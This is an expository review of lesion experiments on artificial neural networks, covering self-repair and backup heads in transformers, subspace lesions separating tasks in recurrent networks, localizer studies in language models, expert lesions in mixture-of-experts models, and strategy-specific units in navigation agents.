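Redundancy can make a needed part look unneeded. Damage to one side of the brain often has little effect, while damage to both sides can be catastrophic even if the total amount of damage is the same. *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, 2013) reproduced this difference in an artificial network.

In language models, a lesion can also change what the remaining parts do. Most of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between words, and a block of ordinary units. Both add their output to a running total that later layers take as input, and the model converts the final total into a score for each possible next word.

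In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the attention heads of one layer at a time from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B while it completed 1,209 factual statements. To remove a layer's heads, they replaced the layer's output with its output for other statements. The model's score for its preferred word usually fell by less than the layer had directly contributed. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late blocks of units that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less. These changes made up about 70% of the loss from removing a middle layer. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not learned to compensate through training with missing units.

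*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the test to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after the head was removed. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling. The model divides the running total by its overall size before scoring words, and removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so everything left counts for more.

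Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a case where other researchers had already identified the backups. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 favours "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 2.57, partly because three heads copy the name. Removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

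To find backups, Gong and colleagues removed each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and ranked heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking placed a true backup above a non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. For a strict version of the random control, they chose the 16 of 5,000 random three-head sets that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the model's output. Removing these sets instead of the main heads did not expose the backups, and the ranking's success rate fell to 40%, no better than chance.

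Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every recording and every single lesion of the intact network. Sorting by task variance would also miss such a backup. A unit that stays silent until another cluster fails has a task variance of zero, so the initial threshold would discard it. Lesioning one cluster at a time would also never remove the unit together with the cluster it replaces.

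Ahmad and colleagues dispute that compensating parts are dormant. When they weakened the main units behind a true-or-false verdict step by step, 68 of the 81 downstream units and directions they tested responded roughly in proportion. Most of the 68 had been counteracting the main signal all along, and did so less as it weakened. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, likewise found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in ordinary use in five of seven model families. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict how strongly a part would respond from how closely its incoming weights matched the main unit's output. A researcher could therefore use the weights to choose which parts to remove together before making any lesion.

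## What if tasks are separated along directions that no single unit follows?

Sorting units into clusters can reveal a separation between two tasks only if different units serve them. For example, a network might have two units whose activities can be positive or negative. A stimulus *s*, either 1 or −1, produces the activities (*s*, *s*) in task A and (*s*, −*s*) in task B. Activity varies along the direction (1, 1) in task A and along (1, −1) in task B, but each unit has a variance of 1 in both tasks and therefore an FTV of 0.

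Suppose the answer to task A is half the sum of the two activities, and the answer to task B is half their difference. Both answers then equal *s*. If an experimenter silences either unit, both answers shrink to *s*/2, so the lesion harms the two tasks equally. The experimenter can instead remove a direction, by subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it:

$$r' = r - (r \cdot v)\,v$$

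Here *r* is the list of activities and *v* is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction. Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 changes task A's activity to (0, 0) and leaves task B's unchanged. Removing (1, −1)/√2 does the opposite. The two lesions form a double dissociation, although neither unit is specialized.

In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) treat these orthogonal subspaces as modules of the whole population. Separate groups of units are a special case, because the axes of one group are at right angles to those of the other.

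### Clusters that do not line up with units

Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks also have clusters, but that these are "simply not aligned to unit axes", so sorting units by task variance misses them. They argued that computations that could interfere with each other need orthogonal subspaces, and that these subspaces tend to align with unit axes when activity is penalized and cannot be negative.

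Orthogonal patterns of activity can share units only if some activities are negative. Two patterns are orthogonal if the products of their activities, unit by unit, add up to zero. Without negative activities, no product is negative, so every unit must have zero activity in at least one of the patterns. With tanh units, positive and negative products can cancel. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, even though both use both units.

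Driscoll and colleagues' evidence for tanh networks was indirect. The six lesions they reported were all in a softplus network. They also compared how variance was spread over the units in each pair of task periods, and found a similar pattern of resemblances in tanh networks and in other trained networks. But this comparison starts from the variances of single units, so it would miss the separation in the two-unit example, where each unit's variance is the same in both tasks.

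A more direct method compares the subspaces themselves. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activity varies most in one task, and the researcher measures how much of another task's variance lies along them. In softplus networks, Driscoll and colleagues found that two category-matching tasks largely shared a subspace while a stimulus was on. The subspaces of a delayed "away" task and an immediate "toward" task overlapped little. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar mixture in 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. While the rule cue was on, four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, but the fifth, a sequential task that required working memory, used a subspace nearly orthogonal to theirs.

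These comparisons show where activity varies, but an experimenter has to remove a subspace to find out whether the network needs it for one task and not for another.

### Three families of transformation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla did this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They looked for a table of numbers, *Q*, that turns the list of unit activities, *h*, into a new list with three blocks:

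$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first block should serve task A, and the second should serve task B. The third, the residual, holds everything else. Without it, the search would have to assign all the network's activity to one task or the other.

They compared three families of *Q*, each containing the one before. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units. An orthogonal map rotates the activity, so a block can consist of directions that mix many units, but these directions stay at right angles. An invertible linear map can also stretch the activity by different amounts in different directions, so it can separate tasks whose directions are not at right angles.

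For example, suppose task A moves activity along (1, 0) and task B moves it along (1, 1). No rotation can put these on separate axes, because they are 45 degrees apart and rotations preserve angles. But the map

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

leaves (1, 0) where it is and turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). Setting the first new coordinate to zero and then reversing the map removes task A's activity and leaves task B's intact.

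The condition number measures how unevenly a map stretches. It is the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest, which is 1 for a rotation and about 2.6 for this map. If task B moved activity along (1, 0.01), almost the same direction as task A, a map that separated the two tasks would have a condition number of about 200. Saha and colleagues penalized high condition numbers to discourage maps that separate two tasks by magnifying tiny differences between them.

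For recurrent networks, they trained *Q* together with two simple linear readouts, *f*_A and *f*_B, to minimize

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(f_A(z_A), y^A) + L_{\text{task}}(f_B(z_B), y^B) + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first two terms are the errors in predicting each task's correct outputs, *y*, from its own block. The last is a penalty that depends on the family, such as the one on the condition number. This objective rewards each block for containing enough information to perform its task, but not for leaving out information about the other task, so a map can succeed in training and still fail the lesion test.

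### The double-dissociation index

To lesion a subspace, Saha and colleagues applied *Q* to the network's activity at every time step, set one block to zero, reversed the transformation and let the network continue. They tested each lesion on 500 new trials per task and summarized the damage in an index:

$$\text{index} = \min(T_A, T_B) - \max(C_A, C_B)$$

The targeted drops, *T*_A and *T*_B, are the accuracy each task loses from the lesion aimed at it. The collateral drops, *C*_A and *C*_B, are the accuracy each task loses from the lesion aimed at the other task. The index is the smaller targeted drop minus the larger collateral drop, with negative results set to 0. If it is positive, each task loses more accuracy from its own lesion than from the other, so one lesion simply being larger cannot explain the result. An index of 0 can mean that the lesions did nothing or that they damaged both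 tasks.

In one example, ten tanh networks judged either the colour or the motion of a display, depending on a cue. Intact, they averaged 87.2% accuracy on each judgement. Without the motion subspace, they scored 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Without the colour subspace, they scored 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The targeted drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so these averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.278. Guessing between the two possible answers gives 50%, so even a perfect pair of lesions, each reducing only its target judgement to guessing, would score only about 0.37.

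### Results in softplus and tanh networks

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units, either softplus or tanh, on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 study. Both kinds of network exceeded 95% accuracy on every task. They mainly compared the immediate "away" task with the decision with modality 1 alone, which Yang and colleagues had found to use nearly separate units in softplus networks. For this pair, 74% of units in the new softplus network had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

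| How the lesioned subspaces were chosen | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found by training | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the units with the most extreme FTVs did so much collateral damage that the index was 0, and searching for a better group of units hardly helped. A rotation produced a clear double dissociation. The invertible map produced a stronger one, in which the smaller targeted drop exceeded the larger collateral drop by 47 percentage points. These results directly support what Driscoll and colleagues had inferred from correlations, at least for one pair of very different tasks.

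In the softplus network, the invertible map scored slightly lower than the rotation even though every rotation is also an invertible map, so the search does not always find the best map. Saha and colleagues saved a copy every 100 rounds of training and kept the one that did best on a stand-in for the index, which may not have had the highest index. The two values for invertible maps are also the highest over all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried, which biases the values somewhat upward.

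Subspace lesions can also make the activity of softplus units negative, which never happens normally. For example, if two units have activities of 3 and 1, removing the direction (1, 1) leaves 1 and −1. Part of the damage could therefore come from putting the network in a state it never normally enters. Tanh units can normally have negative activity, so this problem does not affect the tanh results.

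### When only the most flexible maps work

In the colour and motion networks, only the third family, invertible maps, showed much separation between the tasks. Saha and colleagues tried subspaces of 2 to 50 dimensions, and neither groups of units nor rotations gave an index much above zero at any size. With invertible maps, the index rose to an average of 0.277 at 15 dimensions and then levelled off. The directions these networks need for the two judgements are therefore probably not at right angles.

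Removing the residual lowered accuracy to about 72% on both judgements. The networks relied on shared or duplicated activity as well as on the two selective subspaces, so the tasks were only partly separated.

Saha and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using regression to find the single direction that best predicts each variable. The motion direction accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, the colour direction accounted for 76% of the variance in colour, and the two were almost at right angles. Yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Activity along a direction can therefore predict a variable well even when removing that direction has little effect on performance, just as removing a selective unit can have little effect.

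### Vision and language models

For models that other researchers had already trained, Saha and colleagues used pairs of examples that match in one property and differ in another. For vision, where the properties were content and style, they redrew each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. Training brought images of the same scene close together in one subspace and images in the same style together in the other. For language, they used sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different meanings.

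They tested these models without lesioning them, by checking whether an item's nearest neighbours in a subspace shared the right property. For images, the style ratio compares how often an image's 99 nearest neighbours share its style in the style subspace and in the content subspace. The content ratio does the same for content, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences, the score is the correct subspace's success rate minus the other subspace's, divided by the correct subspace's rate. A score of 0 means the correct subspace has no advantage, and 1 means the other subspace never finds the match. The table gives results for Swin-Base, a vision model, and Pythia 410M, a small language model.

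| Transformation | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base | Grammar score, Pythia 410M | Meaning score, Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible map | 16.08 | 5.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

These language results come from Pythia 410M, as in the table's caption. The study's main text attributes them to GPT-2 XL, a larger model, but the appendix lists the same numbers under Pythia 410M. GPT-2 XL shows a similar pattern. Its scores are 0 for both grammar and meaning under permutations, 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning under rotations, and 0.95 and 0.79 under invertible maps.

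Most of the vision models also separated content from style best under invertible maps. The main exceptions were the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, whose style ratios stayed between 1.08 and 1.25.

These results show that information about the two properties lies along different directions. Showing that the models also use those directions for different jobs would require removing a subspace and measuring what the model can no longer do, which Saha and colleagues name as the natural next step. Removing the best predictive directions had hardly affected the recurrent networks, so a direction can carry information that a network hardly needs.

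### Could the transformation create the separation?

A flexible enough transformation could separate tasks that the network itself does not separate. Other researchers have studied this problem in distributed alignment search, a related method that learns a rotation of a model's activity, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with their values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method and applied it to a language model.

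Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a test is uninformative if the transformation can be any invertible function, because under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm then matches any network that solves the task. In practice, even networks that could not do the task passed. Pythia 410M began to learn a task of completing sentences with the right name only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect matches at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

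This is reassuring for the results with rotations. Sutter and colleagues did not test invertible linear maps, which are freer than rotations but far more restricted than the nonlinear maps that matched untrained models. The evidence on invertible linear maps comes from Saha and colleagues' own controls.

Each learned map in the colour and motion networks was compared with 100 random maps that stretched activity by exactly the same amounts but in different directions. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261 in this comparison, and the random ones 0.0009. New maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Neither stretching alone nor training on arbitrary labels therefore creates a double dissociation.

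Shuffling is a fairly easy control to pass, because it leaves the map nothing real to learn. Pairs of tasks that share most of their steps are a harder test, since the labels are real and the map has just as much freedom. The modality 1 decision paired with its delayed version reached an index of at most 0.052 in the softplus network and 0.000 in the tanh network. Paired with the version that adds a second modality to ignore, the same decision reached at most 0.048 and 0.002. Similarly, in images of handwritten digits, the method separated content from style but not from the digit's identity, which the content already determines.

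Together, these controls make it unlikely that the maps can create arbitrary separations, but they are less informative about how much of a given score comes from stretching. In tests with different subspace sizes for the vision model, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, far above the 200 needed to separate two nearly identical directions in the earlier example. Saha and colleagues found successful separations over a wide range of condition numbers, so the result does not depend on those extreme maps.

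### Dormant directions

Even after a rotation, an intervention on a direction can mislead, because it can change a model's output through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For example, two inputs might produce the activities (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second could change the output but stays at 0 for both inputs.

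The direction (1, 1)/√2 combines a coordinate that carries the difference between the inputs but has no effect on the output with one that has an effect but is normally dormant. If we replace the activity along this direction with its value from the first input while the model processes the second, the activity changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate and changes the output, so the direction falsely appears to carry the difference between the inputs to the output.

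The same arithmetic applies to lesions. Removing this direction from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which disturbs the output even though the network never used the second coordinate. Saha and colleagues trained their maps to find information rather than to change behaviour, which makes such directions less likely. However, their choice among saved maps favoured large selective effects. Testing on new trials does not solve the problem, because the same dormant direction would affect the output there too.

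Makelov and colleagues recommend tracing how a candidate direction connects to the rest of the model, as they did for one that faithfully represented the position of a name. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is too broad and would also reject intuitive, desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Neither side disputes the arithmetic, which implies that a selective lesion is stronger evidence when researchers also know what normally activates the direction and which parts of the model read from it.

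### The need for labelled examples

Searching for subspaces requires labelled examples of both tasks. For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues had to know which task each trial belonged to and what the correct output was. For images and sentences, they needed pairs that matched in one chosen property and differed in another. Sorting units by task variance also requires the researcher to run every task, but not to know the correct answers, and it can group units into clusters that nobody anticipated.

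Each search also handles only two tasks. Covering every pair of the 20 tasks in the 2019 study would take 190 searches, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether the method can divide activity among more than two functions at once. The researcher must also set the size of each subspace in advance or try several sizes. A subspace that serves a task missing from the examples would most likely end up in the residual, mixed with everything else the two chosen tasks do not need.

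A method without labels would avoid this limit. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a model's whole activity into subspaces that need not line up with units, using only the distances between neighbouring points of activity. Most of the resulting subspaces were interpretable and consistent, but the division was too coarse, so one subspace could contain several functions that a search with labels would separate.

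## What have similar tests found in vision models, language models and trained agents?

The 2019 networks received a few angles and strengths as input, but two other projects computed task variance in recurrent networks that process images. In the first, Yang, Ganichev and colleagues trained a network to follow written instructions about short sequences of images (*A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, 2018). For example, the network might have to report whether the current image contains a red circle, or point to the last letter "b" it saw. The dataset, COG, has 44 tasks built from eight basic operations, such as selecting an object, reading its colour or checking whether two attributes are equal. One part of the network processes the images, another processes the instruction, and a recurrent controller combines the two and directs attention.

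The researchers ran 256 examples of each task, computed the task variance of every controller unit, and clustered the units by their variance profiles across tasks. They left out tasks on which the network scored below 90%. The units formed groups with similar profiles, as in the smaller networks, but the researchers did not lesion these groups.

Task variance also measures something slightly different here. In the 20-task networks, a unit that signals only the rule has zero task variance. In COG, a single task covers many instructions, such as finding a red object and finding a blue one, so a unit that tracks only the colour word in the instruction has positive task variance even if it never responds to an image.

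Better evidence that tasks share steps comes from training networks on 43 of the tasks and testing them on the one left out. The reported score for each omitted task is from the best of ten networks. These scores averaged 85.4%, compared with 26.7% for guessing and 95.7% for tasks in the training set. The controller's average activity also changed in a similar direction whenever a shape task was replaced by the matching colour task. That direction is a pattern across the whole population of units, so it does not show that a particular cluster handles colour.

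### Removing clusters from a working-memory network

Sikarwar and Zhang (2023) did lesion their clusters in *Decoding the Enigma*. They trained several kinds of network on ten visual memory tasks, such as recalling which squares of a grid lit up, spotting a change in a set of bars, and recalling patterns in order. The network received a learned list of numbers identifying the task. They analyzed a network of 256 LSTM units, which are recurrent units with a protected memory, and used the silhouette score to settle on eight clusters. Disabling one cluster did the most damage to the two tasks that require remembering a series of patterns, while disabling another most impaired change detection.

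These lesions were milder than those in the 2019 study. Each task had its own output weights, and Sikarwar and Zhang zeroed only the weights from the cluster to these outputs, so the cluster's units could still influence the rest of the network through their recurrent connections. The result therefore shows which units each task's output depends on directly, but a cluster that stores a memory and passes it to other units could appear unnecessary.

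These tasks also used different images, unlike the "toward" and "away" tasks, so a unit that responds to coloured bars would vary mostly in the change-detection task, whether or not it helps perform that task.

Sikarwar and Zhang found clusters mostly in their smaller networks, which fits the earlier evidence that tight limits on capacity can increase modularity. If the pattern held generally, clusters would be harder to find in large models.

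One of their tasks gives the network no constant rule input. A cue image tells the network whether to judge left against right or top against bottom, and the network then has to apply that rule to later images that do not repeat the cue. An LSTM network with 1,024 units kept the rule in its own activity, which fell into two groups during the later images according to the current rule, not the correct answer.

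### Faces and objects

Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks to recognize both faces and objects, two tasks that the human brain handles in partly separate areas. They then ranked the units by their importance for each task and removed the top-ranked ones. Han and colleagues describe the outcome as a spontaneous split into two subnetworks, one for faces and one for objects.

The result from Dobs and colleagues contrasts with the image classifiers that Hod and colleagues studied, in which groups of strongly linked units did not consistently serve the same classes. One reason may be that telling faces apart and sorting objects into categories are different problems, whereas the classes of an ordinary image classifier can share most of the processing steps. The methods also differed, since Dobs and colleagues chose units by their importance for a known task, while Hod and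 colleagues grouped them without using the tasks.

### Localizers in language models

A language model usually has no separate rule input. The text indicates what to do, and one passage can require several abilities at once. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, which may take deduction, an understanding of the characters' motives and some physics. No one has a complete list of the tasks a language model can perform, so a researcher cannot run all of them and sort the units by their profiles.

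Researchers have instead borrowed the localizer, a method neuroscientists use to find the brain areas behind a particular ability. They give the network two sets of inputs that are as similar as possible, except that only one requires the ability. They rank the units by how much more active each unit is for that set, then remove the top 1% or so.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They ranked units by Welch's *t*, a standard measure of how reliably two averages differ:

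$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here *m* is a unit's average activity for one set of inputs, *s* is the standard deviation of that activity, and *n* is the number of inputs in the set. Suppose a unit averages 0.6 for sentences and 0.4 for non-words. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for both sets, *t* is about 4.4. If the standard deviation is 0.1, *t* is about 21.9, because the same difference is much more consistent across inputs.

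A localizer and task variance can give opposite results for the same unit. Task variance misses the unit from the earlier example, which stays at 1 during one task and at 0 during the others, but a localizer would rank it near the top. A localizer would miss a unit that is at 0 for half the stimuli in one task and at 1 for the other half, but stays at 0.5 throughout a second task. Its task variance is 0.25 in the first task and 0 in the second, but its average is 0.5 in both, so *t* is 0. A localizer therefore finds units that signal which kind of input is present, and can miss units that process the input's details.

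AlKhamissi and colleagues removed between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten language models and tested them on three sets of language tasks. Even the smallest lesion reduced performance, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random sets of the same size. After the 1% lesion, five models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produced nonsense. After random lesions, four of the five still completed it correctly, and the fifth wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb".

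The models clearly need these units for language, but that does not show the units are dedicated to it, because a model that can no longer produce coherent text will fail at almost any task given in words. Among language tasks, removing the units impaired judgments of a sentence's acceptability and sentiment much more than performance on two tasks that require drawing inferences from sentences.

The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that serve demanding reasoning and units that serve theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Only three of the ten models did worse on hard mathematics problems after losing the reasoning units than after losing random units. Four did worse on questions about false beliefs after losing the theory-of-mind units than after losing random units.

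### Localizers that found the wrong units

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models*, tested the last two localizers more thoroughly, in 11 language models and five models that also accept images. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about a person's outdated belief with ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with the effects of zeroing the bottom 1% and 15 random sets.

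Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random ones. The localizers also did not separate the two abilities, since on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units chosen for mathematics did more damage than removing those chosen for theory of mind.

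The choice of stimuli probably explains part of this. Easy and hard sums both require arithmetic, so comparing them cancels out the units that do arithmetic equally in both and leaves units that respond to difficulty or to longer numbers. With only ten stories per set, chance can also strongly affect which units rank highest. The localizer always returns the top 1% of units, just as k-means always returns clusters. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer, it would return about 1,311 units even if none of them truly distinguished the two sets.

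The kind of unit may also matter. Both studies recorded the output of each layer, which is a running total that all earlier layers have added to. Setting one of its entries to zero erases everything those layers have added there, whatever its purpose. Entries can also be negative, so a unit at the bottom of a ranking by signed activity may be strongly negative rather than inactive. This could explain why removing the bottom units caused damage. Jamaa and colleagues recommend testing a wider range of stimuli and examining the units inside each layer.

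Narrower functions seem easier to locate. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports removing the neurons most important for recognizing each part of speech from Meta's Llama-3. Removing the verb neurons changed the model's label for 46.3% of verbs, and removing the adjective neurons changed it for 59.2% of adjectives, compared with 4.5% and 4.1% for random neurons. These results show that the neurons matter for their own part of speech, but a double dissociation would also require testing adjectives after removing the verb neurons, and verbs after removing the adjective neurons. Related grammatical functions may well share neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) report such sharing among several kinds of agreement, including agreement between a subject and its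 verb.

### Forty-six tasks in six large models

The broadest test so far is the 2026 study by Han and colleagues. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They built pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, instead of comparing two broad sets of inputs.

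They ranked the neurons inside each layer by attribution patching, which estimates how much a neuron contributes to choosing the right answer:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here *z* is the neuron's activity for each problem, and *L* is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for the first sum and 1 for the second, and each extra unit of activity raises *L* by 0.2. Its attribution is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. A neuron with the same difference in activity but no effect on *L* has an attribution of 0. A localizer would score both neurons the same because it uses only the difference in activity.

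For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons in each set, that would be about 457 and 117 shared neurons, compared with about two if the sets were random.

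Even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons, but tasks in different domains share far more of them than expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from neurons that help with any answer, or with one kind of answer. The researchers scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, so a neuron that generally favours numbers could rank highly in many arithmetic tasks.

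To test whether the models depend on these neurons, Han and colleagues replaced the activity of one task's top neurons while the model performed another task. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. The replacement values came from the alternative version of the second task's problem, so they both removed the right information and pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Replacing the activity with its mean or with zero gave similar results.

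| Domain of the removed neurons | Tasks | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks by an average of 25.9% within the same domain and 2.5% across domains. Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight lowers that average to about 19%. The separation is weakest for social reasoning, where removing the neurons for one task had little effect on the other social tasks.

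Accuracy before the lesions was similar in all four domains, between 81% and 85%, so a large difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. Shared vocabulary is another possible explanation, since social problems mention feelings and physical problems mention materials. To test this, Han and colleagues analyzed GPT-2, which represents such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from each other.

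This is much stronger evidence of specialization than the localizers provided, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell why. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer, used closely matched problems, looked inside the layers and removed a smaller share of the units (0.1% rather than 1%).

According to Han and colleagues, the energy savings discussed earlier cannot fully explain why networks specialize, because nothing in these models' training objective penalizes the number of active neurons. They suggest that specialization reduces interference. A model that uses several kinds of reasoning on the same text has to keep their signals apart, and training that improves one kind can disrupt another if both rely on the same neurons.

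The separation is between broad domains. A domain such as formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and computer code, so its neurons may serve steps that many tasks share, as most clusters did in the smaller networks. The 46 tasks are a small part of what these models can do, so some of these neurons may also serve untested tasks.

### Experts as larger units

Some language models are divided into parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Training determines what each expert does.

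Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, lesioned the experts of OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses eight per layer for each piece of text. Because there are only 1,024 experts, they could lesion each one separately, which is impractical for single neurons in a large model. After each lesion, they tested the model's grammar with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, and its grasp of meaning by asking how similar two sentences were. They restored the model before lesioning the next expert.

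Next, Wang and colleagues damaged the experts that mattered for one ability together, starting with the most important 10% and adding 10% at a time. This helps to reveal experts that compensate for one another. Damage to the two sets produced different deficits, which they compared with the speech of patients. Grammatical problems like those in Broca's aphasia came from damage spread over many experts, while fluent but confused speech, as in Wernicke's aphasia, came from more localized damage.

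The researchers damaged an expert by replacing its weights with random numbers of moderate size. The router could still choose the expert, which then added noise to the model's activity. Some of the harm may therefore come from the noise rather than from the loss of the expert's function, and an expert that the router uses often would do more harm simply because it adds noise more often. Comparing the results with those from silencing experts, or from damaging other experts that the router uses equally often, would help to separate these effects.

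Retraining the undamaged experts partly restored the lost abilities. Experts that had not been essential for grammar or meaning could evidently learn to help with them, so a model's division of labour can change with further training.

### Agents with two navigation strategies

In the experiments so far, each task was a separate problem with its own correct answers. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, studied a single network that learned two ways of reaching the same goal, which is close to having two policies.

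The agents moved around a grid of eight by eight squares, each containing a different object. They started each trial with rough estimates of where the goal and a few landmarks were. At every step, they could move to a neighbouring square by choosing either a direction, such as left, or the object in that square. Choosing directions suits a vector-based strategy of heading toward the goal's estimated position, while choosing objects suits a transition-based strategy, which relies on knowing which object to visit next. The objects and landmarks changed on every trial, so the agents could not memorize a route.

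Lan and colleagues trained 20 agents from different starting weights by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward. Each agent had 100 LSTM units. On some trials it could use only directions, on others only objects, and on others either. An input indicated which kinds of choice were available, much like a rule input, but nothing indicated which to use when both were available. On those trials, the agents chose directions on 73.2% of steps and tended to switch to objects next to a landmark or the goal. People behaved very similarly in a version of the same experiment.

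To find the units behind each strategy, the researchers measured how well each unit's activity predicted the network's scores for the four directions and for the four neighbouring objects. They called the ten units that best predicted the direction scores "vector" units and the ten that best predicted the object scores "transition" units. As a control, they took the ten that predicted both worst. (A figure caption gives 20 units per group, but the 600 units in one of their statistical tests match three groups of ten in 20 agents.)

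On trials with directions only, agents took more extra steps after losing only the vector units than after losing only the transition units. On trials with objects only, the reverse was true. This double dissociation meets the stricter test described earlier, and it was consistent across 20 agents, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

When the agents were free to choose, the lesions also changed which strategy they used. They chose directions less often without the vector units and objects less often without the transition units. Their routes were longer after either lesion than after silencing the control units. An agent that loses part of one strategy can therefore still reach the goal by relying more on the other, so a test that recorded only whether it arrived could miss the change.

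The researchers selected units that predicted the output, and directions and objects had separate output units, so the groups might simply relay decisions made elsewhere. But each group also carried the information its strategy needs, which suggests that it does more. The vector units carried the most accurate information about the agent's position and the goal's position, while the transition units were better at showing whether the agent was next to a landmark or the goal.

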